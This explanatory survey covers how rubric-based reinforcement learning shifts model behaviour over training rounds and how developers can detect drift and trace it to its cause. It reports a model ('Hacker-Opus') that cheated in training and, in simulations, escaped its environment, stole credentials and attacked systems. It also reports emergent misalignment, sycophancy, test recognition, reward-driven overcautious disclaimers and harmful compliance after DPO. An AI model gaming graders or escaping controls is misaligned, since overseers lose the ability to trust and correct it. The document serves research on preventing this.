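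The trend may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (tasks whose answers a program can check). The effect did not appear. This was one person's project on a training course, but the code, training documents and test outputs are public, so others can check it. Olmo 3 and o3 had different developers and training recipes, so the null result on Olmo 3 does not refute the rise on o3. It does mean that reinforcement learning can improve a model without making it noticeably more attentive to its grader.

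### Damage that stayed within graded tasks

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic tested what happens when training rewards cheating on a large scale. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments that they knew it could exploit. The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, cheated during training and then went further in simulations, where it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get the answers to a test. The checkpoint it was trained from never made such an attack.

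But according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hacker-Opus did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmark or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet unless the researchers told it that the task would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment.

Earlier work had found much wider effects. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then recommended theft as a way to make money and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. They called this emergent misalignment. Anthropic found something similar that year. According to a summary of that study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), models that learned to exploit their coding tasks then misbehaved on unrelated evaluations.

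One possible reason for the difference is how the training presented the behaviour. Evans and colleagues found that a model could write insecure code for a user's cybersecurity class without becoming worse in general. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Hacker-Opus may likewise have treated cheating as part of passing its training, and so had no reason to see itself as a villain. This is speculation, because nobody has tested it on Hacker-Opus.

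The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist argues that reflexes carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, while elaborate plans to reach a goal stay with the situations that rewarded them. Reflexes here are quick habits that need no reasoning, such as a clickbait style that persists even after a user objects. Goblins fit this description well, as do the long answers, disclaimers and false claims of completeness that rubric rewards have produced in experiments.

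According to the blog, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew a related distinction between graders. A model can hack an automatic checker outright, but it can only flatter or otherwise game a grader that applies a rubric. He thinks models correctly see people as more like rubric graders, so they misbehave towards users in subtler ways. If he is right, the boundary around Hacker-Opus gives little reason to expect that habits learned from rubrics will stay within training. A medical question in a rubric dataset looks much like one from a patient, so the model has no obvious sign that it should keep its training habits out of the answer.

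### When the spread helps

Good habits can spread too, and OpenAI has used rubrics to spread them. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that tested them in 12 fields. Each conversation had its own criteria. In one, a user preparing a blog post asks whether a study the assistant cited earlier is real, and the criteria require the assistant to retract the claim clearly, invent no citations and offer only claims the user can check.

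These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and ordinary reinforcement learning data made up the rest. The researchers also trained a comparison model on ordinary data alone, with the same amount of computing. On held-out conversations of the same kind, the average score was 0.607 with the new data and 0.406 without it. The researchers then ran 53 evaluations that other people had built for other purposes, on subjects including deception, cheating on tasks and health.

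| Result on the 53 evaluations | Number |
|---|---|
| Better than the comparison model | 44 |
| Significantly better | 30 |
| Significantly worse | 3 |

The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. To rule out overlap between training and testing as the explanation, the researchers trained another model whose special 5% consisted only of health conversations. It improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of cheating in code and of deception in the model's reasoning. A model whose special data excluded health and science improved on health and mental health evaluations.

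The health experiment is the clearest evidence that rubric rewards in one field can change behaviour in others. It changed the conversations and the criteria at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Much of the benefit might come from practising difficult conversations, whatever the exact rules. The three regressions also show that a broad average improvement can hide local losses.

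When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned both models to give unsafe medical answers, the one trained on beneficial traits deteriorated less on alignment tests than the comparison model. It also resisted harmful instructions in prompts but still followed beneficial ones. The researchers say they have not yet isolated the source of these effects.

OpenAI wanted honesty about health to carry over to code, so this result was not drift. A priority written into health rules without much thought could carry over just as easily, and would be harder to train away. OpenAI does not present its 15 traits as a settled list, and writes that choosing values for AI systems needs public deliberation.

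### What a rule implies about the model

Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have, argues that training a model on narrow rules may give it a poor picture of itself. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this is not in the person's interest. A model trained to follow this rule might draw the broader lesson that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Anthropic therefore prefers to explain the reasons behind good behaviour and cultivate judgement, though it keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters.

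If the argument is right, a patch can do harm that no calculation of weights would reveal. The rule it adds might carry a small share of the reward and conflict with nothing else in the rubric, yet have its main effect on prompts where it does not apply.

The insecure-code experiments support the general mechanism. The same code had different effects depending on the reason for writing it, so the model seems to have learned something about its own character as well as a skill. Some of the same researchers found that training a model to use 19th-century names for birds made it express 19th-century opinions about women. These were strange or harmful lessons, though, and a well-meant rule that is slightly too rigid may have a much weaker effect.

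OpenAI's health experiment shows that training in a narrow field need not produce a narrow or defensive character. Its criteria were specific, but each was written for the conversation it judged, and the researchers steered the data towards cases where blanket refusal would fail. These criteria differ from the rules the constitution warns about, which apply to every conversation regardless of circumstances. A patch written for one failure risks becoming such a rule when developers apply it everywhere.

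With Hacker-Opus, by contrast, training rewarded a great deal of bad behaviour, but the model's conduct outside graded tasks hardly changed. Mentions of goblins spread widely, but OpenAI reported no sign that the habit affected anything except the model's choice of words.

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical models come closest to the constitution's example. After training, their answers met far more of the criteria for safety disclaimers, but judges rated the answers slightly less safe. The reward for disclaimers is enough to explain this result, though it also looks like a model protecting itself from blame. The researchers tested only medical answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that nobody has directly compared OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's. A more specific test would train one copy of a model on the rule "always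 recommend a professional" and another on a version of the rule that says when and why to do so, then check both on something unrelated, such as whether they admit their own mistakes in code.

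## Detecting drift between rounds and tracing its source

That experiment would start with a known rule and look for its effects. Developers who have already trained for several rounds can usually see that the model has changed, but not why. They can audit the training by working backwards from the change in four steps: measure how far the model has moved, check whether the grader has changed too, find out which features of an answer raise its reward, and then remove suspect rules to see whether the change disappears.

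### Measuring the distance from the start

Detecting drift requires a probe set, a fixed collection of test prompts that are never used in training. After each round, developers give these prompts to the new model and compare its answers with those of the previous round's model and the original model.

Comparing each round's model with the original catches slow drift that comparisons between consecutive rounds can miss. Suppose a measure of courtesy falls by 1.5 points every round, and the developers have set an alarm for any fall of 2 points between one round and the next. After six rounds, courtesy is 9 points lower and the alarm has not gone off. An alarm for a 2-point fall from the original model would have gone off after the second round, when the total fall reached 3 points.

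Larger shifts also take less data to confirm. For a habit that appears in about half of all answers, distinguishing a 1.5-point change from chance takes roughly 8,900 independent answers from each model, compared with about 250 for a 9-point change.

Some of the distance from the original will be intentional. If courtesy has fallen 9 points and the developers decided in round 2 to accept a 4-point loss, only the other 5 points need explaining.

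Most of the probes should force a choice between two goals, for example with a question that the model can't answer both warmly and in one sentence. The exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap can signal trouble within a run, but neither was designed to compare priorities across rounds.

### How researchers have measured values

Bhatia and colleagues used 550 questions as a probe set. They started with 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries, removed purely factual questions and sampled 50 for each topic. At every checkpoint, the model answered each question five times, and the researchers averaged GPT-4o's stance ratings by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's ratings on 92% of them.

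The researchers measured both the size of each shift and its drift time, the fraction of a training stage that passes before a stance gets close to its highest or lowest level. For the Llama model trained on WildChat, the 0.38 rise in neutrality on immigration took only 9% of the supervised fine-tuning stage. The training data explains the direction, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. A developer who tests only the finished model would miss how early the shift came and might blame a later stage.

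Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training changes values very little, but their results vary by topic. The table shows how much training on UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, changed the probability of a supportive stance. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model and a KL penalty, and SimPO is similar to DPO but needs no reference model.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
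|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

A shift of 0.27 would be hard for an auditor to ignore. On pairs built to differ in stance, with the supportive answers preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, while PPO left it unchanged. Stance shifted more under PPO when the researchers weakened its KL penalty. They did not test GRPO.

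Liu and colleagues tested whether training shifts a model's answers to questions left out of the training data. They used 460 survey questions on which two demographic groups give different majority answers, and trained models on reworded versions of some of them. On the excluded questions, the models' answers still moved towards those of the group that dominated the training data, though less than on the covered ones. Probe questions can therefore detect a shift that started with different questions, but may understate it.

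The same study shows why a normal score on a probe set can be misleading. The researchers told models that had ended up neutral between Democrats and Republicans to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other side's answer. Models that had been neutral after their first training stage switched on 58% of the relevant questions. Those that had leaned Republican after the first stage and become neutral through later training switched on only 7%. In another test, the researchers scaled down the change that the last training stage had made to the weights. Models whose last stage had reversed their original leaning switched on 48% to 59% of questions, compared with at most 1% for models that had leaned the same way throughout. A patch that restores a drifted model's original probe score may therefore leave it different from the original in ways that appear only under pressure or further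 training.

The training stage that shifted a value also affects how easily developers can reverse the shift. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix removed any leaning. DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to undo a strong leaning, and when the training sequence included GRPO, no mix restored balance for some starting models. These runs used no rubrics, but they suggest that a developer who traces drift to fine-tuning data should correct that data, since a new reward in the next round may not reverse the drift.

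### Looking for changes that nobody predicted

A probe set covers only the traits its designers thought of. For example, OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy when it launched the April update. Automated audits are meant to find traits that probe sets miss by comparing two models' answers and identifying the differences.

The method that Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) present in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* has four steps:

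1. Sort a large bank of prompts into groups by subject, and have both models answer all of them.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group, and ask it to describe a difference.
3. Give that description to another language model, which scores new answers from the same group without knowing which model wrote them.
4. Keep the description only if the scores separate the two models, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

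To check the method, the researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas. The audit identified the persona in every run, even though they counted only prompts on subjects other than the persona. The confirmed descriptions ranked a random pair of answers correctly 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Real training changes were harder to detect. When Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained on another model's reasoning, the audit confirmed 108 of 135 descriptions on one prompt bank and ranked 74% of pairs correctly. For a model with a few edited facts, it confirmed 41 descriptions and ranked 63% of pairs correctly. A single round of patching may change a model even less, which is another reason to run the audit against the original model.

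Any method that samples ordinary answers can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one of every 10,000 answers, 550 prompts answered five times each have a 24% chance of showing it at least once. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) makes such behaviour easier to find by blending the model's normal word probabilities with those it has when a prompt asks for the behaviour. It also revises the simulated user's approach after each attempt. Across four models and eight behaviours, the method beat the baseline in 30 of 32 combinations. But the auditor must name the behaviour first, and the rate measured this way is not the rate users would see.

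Another way to look for unexpected change is model diffing, which compares the models' activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text). Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can try to interpret. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests, only as a hypothetical, that such a comparison might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. Crosscoders, a related tool, learn features for two models together and look for those that only one model has. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover subtle changes from fine-tuning.

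Drift may also involve no new features. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has, so a search for features unique to the new model could find nothing. Even when a new feature appears, it may reflect the fine-tuning text more than the training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a check that adapts the autoencoder in three stages, first to the old model reading the new data, then to the new model reading the old data, and then to the new model reading the new data. Only features that first appear in the last stage are likely to come from training.

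Developers who know which traits worry them can use a simpler internal test. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), researchers averaged a model's activations over 150 examples with a trait and 150 without it, and took the difference as the trait's direction. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the model had moved along each direction. The monitor separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, including on kinds of data it had not seen. It gave little early warning, because it detected significant drift at about the same time as the answers became measurably worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also notes that none of the internal methods it reviews was reported with a null test, which would show how often a method signals drift when there is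 none.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a probe as a test may answer it differently from a user's question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

If training makes a model better at spotting tests, its probe scores can improve between rounds while its behaviour towards users stays the same or gets worse. Developers therefore also need to measure test recognition in every round. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures recognition by counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted and by asking it to tell test transcripts from real ones. A low count of unprompted mentions is only weak reassurance, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning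 it.

Probes are harder for a model to recognise when they are real user requests. But UK AISI points out that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, so a model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test. Ordinary priorities, such as how a model weighs brevity against warmth, are easier to test realistically.

### Separating the grader from the model

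Once the probe scores have moved, the next step is to find out whether the model changed or only the grader did. If the developers replaced both between rounds, they can have each grader score each model's answers:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 66 |
| New model | 63 | 71 |

The headline score rose by 11 points, from 60 to 71. Changing only the grader adds 6 points, because the new grader gives the old model 66. Changing only the model adds 3, because the old grader gives the new model 63. The other 2 points are an interaction, which appears only when the new grader scores the new model. The interaction may come from a real improvement that the old grader missed, or from habits that the new grader shares with the new model and scores more highly. Only an independent check, such as human scores for a sample of answers, can show which explanation is correct.

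If the old grader is no longer available but the developers saved the old model's answers and scores, they lose only one of the four cells. They can still rescore those answers with the new grader, which gives the 66. With the new grader used for both scores, the model improved by 5 points, from 66 to 71.

Average scores can hide more serious changes in a grader. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals, and they distinguish three kinds of change. The table's third column is an inference from how GRPO uses scores, since the researchers did not train a policy on the scores they collected.

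| What changed | Example | Effect on GRPO | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores shifted together | Qwen became more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations | None, if the shift is uniform | Adjust the scale |
| The order changed | Gemma became harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Training favours different answers | Rescore with the new grader, or keep the old one |
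| Scores bunched together | Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score | Most groups teach the model nothing | Do not use the new grader |

Real changes often combine a uniform shift in scores with a change in ranking. Qwen's change was mostly a uniform shift, but 37% of the proposals in the old version's top 30% dropped out of the new version's top 30%. Part of that turnover is noise, because a single version also ranks proposals somewhat differently when it scores them twice. Beyond that noise, the version change added about 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen and 35 for Gemma.

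Mistral's failure would be easy to miss because only its final score had stopped being informative. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and the defect lists it produced on request still separated good proposals from bad ones. A rubric with separate yes-or-no verdicts relies less on one overall score, but a grader that gives one rating for the whole rubric could have the same fault.

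Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls to a new grader are enough to identify the kind of change, if the developers have saved a varied set of examples. They set their thresholds after seeing some of the data, then applied them unchanged to two pairs of commercial models. For both pairs, the test indicated that the scale needed adjusting. They confirmed this result for one pair, the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, on a larger set of proposals.

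### An alarm built on fixed answers

A grader can also change without anyone replacing it, because a provider can update the model behind an API. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tries to detect this with anchors, which are old answers with fixed human scores. A strong grader scores a sample of the answers streaming from a deployed product, and at every fifth position in the stream it also rescores one of 200 anchors. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors, so if the grader's scores for them move relative to the human scores, the grader has changed.

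The alarm works like a series of bets that the grader has become harsher or more lenient. Each bet starts with a stake of 1. If the grader has not changed, the stake has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Scoring five qualities, with two directions for each, requires ten bets. An alarm that goes off when any stake reaches 100 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever being false, however long the monitoring lasts. When Li instead repeated an ordinary significance test after every anchor, the test gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Audits between rounds face the same risk. Developers who test 20 traits in each of six rounds, at the usual 5% threshold, can expect about six false alarms if nothing has changed.

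If the product's scores fall first, the system waits for up to 300 more items before it blames the product, in case the anchors show that the grader is responsible. Li tested this with two real changes to a Gemini grader:

| Change to the grader | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a slightly more lenient model | Detected in 60 of 60 runs | Detected in 50 of 60 runs |
| Given a stricter prompt | Blamed correctly in 110 of 120 runs | Blamed correctly in 120 of 120 runs |

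In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also become worse. Li's rule allows only one cause and treats "grader" as the correct answer in these cases, so a developer who relied on it alone would miss the product's decline. Scoring both the old and new products with both the old and new graders would reveal both changes.

There also have to be enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the system wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated grader changes to the product, because the misleading fall in product scores triggered its alarm before the anchors did. Between training rounds, developers can avoid this error by rescoring every anchor at once. They also need to update the human scores from time to time, because their own standard may change.

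In another case, it is still unclear whether the grader changed. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) studied an agent that chooses among 11 prompting strategies, such as working step by step. A grader compares each answer with one from a fixed strategy, and the agent becomes more likely to choose strategies whose answers win. Liu measured coupling, which is how much an agent's earlier adaptation to one kind of task changes the strategies it settles on for another. A value of 0 means no effect, and Liu treats anything above 0.5 as strong.

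With GPT-4o as the grader, coupling from text tasks to visual ones averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June it was exactly 0 in all eight repeats, and Liu concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the model. But on June 27, five runs through a different access service, with the same named version and settings, gave 1.25. OpenAI might have made an update and then reversed it, or the first service might have sent the requests elsewhere. The June runs might also have failed, which would fit eight results of exactly zero. Liu's study is small, and most of its visual tasks were text descriptions, but the same uncertainty could arise in any audit that relies on a grader the developers do not control. Keeping a frozen open-weight grader and saving every raw verdict would make it much easier to resolve.

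### What each part of the reward favours

If the model really has changed, the third step is to find out what the reward is encouraging. Developers can take pairs of answers that differ in one feature, score both with every rule, and multiply each difference by the rule's weight. Suppose they add a general disclaimer to a set of medical answers and get these results for four rules, each worth 10% of the reward:

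| Rule | Pass rate without disclaimer | Pass rate with disclaimer | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions side effects | 50% | 70% | +0.020 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 60% | 70% | +0.010 |
| Acknowledges uncertainty | 70% | 75% | +0.005 |
| Is concise | 80% | 75% | −0.005 |
| Total | | | +0.030 |

None of these rules requires a disclaimer, but together they reward one, partly because the grader counts a vague warning as a mention of side effects. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.03 with β at 0.1 raised disclaimers from 5% to 24% of answers over six continued rounds.

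*RewardExplainer* (2026) tests a suspected feature by adding it to the lower-scoring of two answers and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher one falls, this is stronger evidence that the feature affects the reward than either edit alone would give. An edit can also change an answer's length or fluency, so the test needs a control edit that leaves the feature unchanged.

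*MetaRubric* used such a control to check whether graders were rewarding what the criteria asked for. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each, removing the content that a criterion required from one and generic statements irrelevant to that criterion from the other.

| Grader | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without generic statements |
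|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Answers kept most of the credit for these criteria even when they no longer contained the specific information the criteria were meant to reward. A developer who read only the rubric would not have known that an answer could usually pass without that information.

Paired edits can also miss a bias that matters in training. Hahm and colleagues tested four reward models on pairs of answers with and without a biased keyword, and all four gave the biased versions lower scores on average. But when a policy generated several answers to each prompt and the same reward models scored them, the biased answers received higher average scores. This can happen if the policy's biased answers are also better in other ways. An audit therefore needs edited pairs to measure a feature's own effect on reward, and the policy's natural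 answers to find out what training will reinforce. OpenAI's goblin investigation used natural answers, so it could not determine how much the word itself had contributed to the reward.

Known biases are a sensible place to start looking for drift. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and were also swayed by answer order and the styles of particular models.

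Detecting sycophancy requires a different kind of comparison, because a single answer that agrees with the user may be sincere. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) removed the user's opinion from the prompt, generated fresh answers and checked whether the substance changed. They used this test for some of the 329 criteria they derived from Anthropic's constitution. They then had a model rank answers according to the constitution, and fitted weights for 89 of the criteria to reproduce its rankings.

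The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, even though it goes against the constitution. When Gaebler and colleagues replaced this reward with a penalty, the trained models became much less sensitive to users' opinions, including on topics left out of training. They trained the models to imitate the highest-scoring answers, so it is unclear how well the correction would hold up under reinforcement learning. Still, the readable weights let the researchers find the cause without first seeing a sycophantic model.

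### Removing one patch at a time

The last step tests whether a suspected patch caused the drift. One version, which takes little compute, is to rescore saved answers without the patch. If the developers kept the grader's verdict on each criterion, they can leave one rule out of the formula and recalculate every reward without calling the grader again. *Rubric Dropout* also avoids extra grader calls. The grader judges all the criteria in one call, so the researchers can train on some of them and still log the full score.

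Removing rules one by one can make a group of overlapping rules look harmless. In the earlier medical rubric, five added rules gave a long answer a lead of 4/15, or 0.27, over a concise one. Removing any one of them still leaves the long answer ahead by 3/14, or 0.21, but removing all five puts the concise answer ahead by 0.10. No single rule causes the reversal, so developers should also remove rules in groups, starting with those that tend to pass and fail together.

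Rescoring existing answers under a different rubric shows which of them would have earned more, but not what the policy would have learned, because a policy trained on that rubric would have written different answers. To find out, the developers have to retrain, which takes much more compute. Testing six patches by removing one at a time takes seven runs, including one with the full rubric, and testing every combination takes 64.

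Starting both runs from a shared checkpoint saves compute. Shao and colleagues did this with a separate reward for citations. They branched their training at step 650 and continued to step 1,300 with and without the reward. The average scores were 60.6 with it and 61.2 without it, so the citation reward was not responsible for the model's gains. They didn't have enough compute to test every combination of their extra rewards. Branching also can't isolate a reward's effects from before the split, because both copies keep whatever the model learned from it by then.

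One training run per version is rarely enough to tell whether a patch changed the model's behavior. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a small Qwen model to use a made-up word by giving extra reward to answers that contained it. In three runs that differed only in random seed, the trained models used the word on 100%, 40% and 70% of the test prompts. With this much variation, a developer who compared one run with a patch and one without it could easily credit the patch with a difference due to chance. Running each version three times would increase the number of runs needed to test six patches from seven to 21.

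Nautiyal also shows that retraining can identify a cause. In an earlier, closely matched set-up, retraining without the answers that had received the extra reward lowered the use of the word by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other answers had no effect. Methods that trace a habit through gradients need less compute but were much less reliable. Ranking training steps by gradient size, without reference to the habit, worked about as well as these targeted methods.

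Comparing activations has worked better on preference data. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) examined OLMo 2, an open model trained with DPO on 378,341 pairs of answers that GPT-4o had graded with a rubric. They compared the model before and after DPO without deciding in advance what to look for. After DPO, adding a harmless formatting instruction such as a word limit sometimes made the model comply with a harmful request it otherwise refused. Ordinary safety tests would have missed this because they leave out such instructions.

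Xiao and Aranguri then ranked all the pairs by how closely each one's effect on the activations matched the new behaviour. In many of the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it. Retraining without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, and retraining with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%. The ranking cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that read every pair. Confirming each result still required a full DPO run.

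*AuditBench* (2026) reports a similar success on a smaller scale. A scan of test transcripts showed that some models were writing the user's next message as well as their own. The researchers traced this to examples marked as good in the training data, corrected those examples and retrained the models.

In both cases the faulty examples visibly contained the behaviour, but drift that spreads through reused outputs may not be visible in any example. Liu and colleagues had models with political, religious or educational leanings answer sets of 5,000 questions from tests of arithmetic, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved towards their teacher's leaning in every combination tested, although the training data contained no opinion questions. A developer could therefore remove every suspicious example from such data and still pass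 the leaning on. Retraining without any of the earlier model's answers would settle whether they caused the drift.

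## Ways to keep drift from building up

Tracing drift to one patch or dataset can take several full training runs, so developers have good reason to limit drift early. They can repair a rubric before training, test each revision before adopting it, change how training uses the rubric, and shorten the list of rules between rounds. Researchers have run multi-round tests of restarting from the base model, but they have tested the methods below only within a single run or on finished answers, and some not at all.

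### Repairing the rubric before training

Most patches respond to a failure that a model has already learned. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for failures before training starts. For each prompt, an attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. For example, if a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A quality judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the scores, confirms that the fault is real and serious. A repair model then makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the fault. The system accepts the change only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer model agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

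The researchers tested the rubrics by checking how often they gave the better of two answers the higher score, averaged over nine test sets.

| How the rubric was made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Repaired from described faults, without example answers | 71.7% |
| Repaired from answers with no deliberate fault | 72.8% |
| Best existing method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

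The second row shows that patching a rubric against failures one has only imagined can reduce accuracy. On a test of subtle errors in following instructions, such patches lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%, perhaps because they penalised valid answers.

The repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria, so they caused little dilution. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66. When Yang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On medical conversations unlike the training data, training with these rubrics raised the 7-billion-parameter model's completeness score from 13.6 to 18.4 and its communication score from 52.7 to 56.3. The best existing method also improved completeness, to 16.1, but lowered communication to 51.2.

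RubricArmor needs many model calls for each prompt, but developers only have to make them once. One model serves as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so it may miss the same faults in all four roles. An unrelated judge or a panel might catch them. The judge looks for faults that seriously harm the task, so it would probably accept an answer that was slightly too curt or too cautious, and drift can consist entirely of such small changes.

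### Testing a revision on two branches

Developers will still need to revise some rubrics after training has begun. *RARE* compared old and new rubrics over 20 steps, using a model trained to write scripts for three types of video, with a shared rubric of six criteria for each type. At the first revision in each run, the researchers split the run into two branches with the same random state and data order, one using the old rubric and the other the new one. On 12 fixed quality measures, scored out of 100 overall, the new rubric's average lead grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20.

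The lead was still growing when the test ended, so its eventual size is unknown. It was also small, and GPT-5.4's own preferences could explain some of it, since GPT-5.4 both wrote the revisions and scored the scripts.

A short test is especially likely to miss habits that start rare. Suppose a revision favours a habit found in 1% of answers, and the constants in the growth equation from the *Beam Model Technical Report* multiply to 0.1 per step. After 20 steps the habit appears in 1.02% of answers, which no practical test could distinguish from 1%. After 1,000 steps it appears in about 16%.

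Developers also cannot tell from twenty steps how the revision will interact with later patches. An average score can rise while one priority weakens, so they should also run their probe set on both branches. They may need to run the branches much longer if the revision affects an important value.

The full runs in *RARE* lasted 94 to 132 steps, so an extra branch of 20 steps adds about 15% to 21% to a run. For routine revisions of a shared rubric, the system uses a check that needs less compute. It rescores 12 to 16 saved scripts and rejects the new rubric if they all get the same reward or if the average reward moves by more than 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The revisions and checks together added only 0.3% to the number of model calls. The checks would catch a broken rubric but would miss a modest shift in priorities.

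*RARE* also prevents dilution by replacing an old criterion each time it adds a new one and keeping the same maximum score, so the other criteria keep their share of the total. When all eight answers fully met a criterion, the most successful version replaced it with a check for flaws in those answers. This version averaged 75.8 points, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics. But a replaced criterion no longer protects the behaviour it used to reward.

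### Training on part of the rubric at a time

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* makes shortcuts less reliable by leaving out a random share of the criteria at each step. It still scores every answer to a prompt on the same subset, so the scores remain comparable.

Suppose two answers each lead their groups by 4 points, one because of a single rule worth 4 and the other because of four rules worth 1 each. If training drops each rule half the time, both leads average 2 points. But the first lead is either 4 or 0, while the second is between 1 and 3 in seven cases out of eight. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from an answer that exploits one rule than from an answer that is better in many ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition rather than a proven explanation of their results.

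The table compares scores from the training grader, GPT-4o-mini, with those from a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on benchmarks not used in training. It gives averages over steps 400 to 600, with the full rubric and with about half the criteria dropped at each step. The gap is the training grader's score minus the reference judge's.

| Model size and subject | Gap, full rubric | Gap, half dropped | Reference score, full rubric | Reference score, half dropped |
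|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, science | 37.2 | 29.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 8 billion, medicine | 40.3 | 38.4 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, science | 46.6 | 43.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 46.9 | 44.4 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 48.1 | 43.9 | 34.4 | 37.8 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 50.0 | 52.5 | 16.3 | 16.3 |

Dropping rubric criteria narrowed the gap by at most about a fifth, and in one case the gap widened. It also slowed the decline in quality but did not prevent it. With the full rubric, the largest science model peaked at 67.5 near step 200 and had lost 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it lost 16.4 points. On medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Stopping near the peak would have helped more, but developers need a stronger judge to identify the peak.

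Near-duplicate rules weaken the method because a copy of a dropped rule can keep rewarding the same behaviour. If five rules repeat one requirement and training drops each independently half the time, all five disappear together in only 3% of steps. The researchers therefore tried grouping rules with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit, which raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

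The 2.8-point gain is doubtful. It comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, the only one the researchers trained twice with each method. Grouped dropout scored 25.1 and 25.9, while ordinary dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1. The two ordinary-dropout runs differ by 3.1 points, more than the claimed gain, so many of the smaller differences in the table could also be due to chance.

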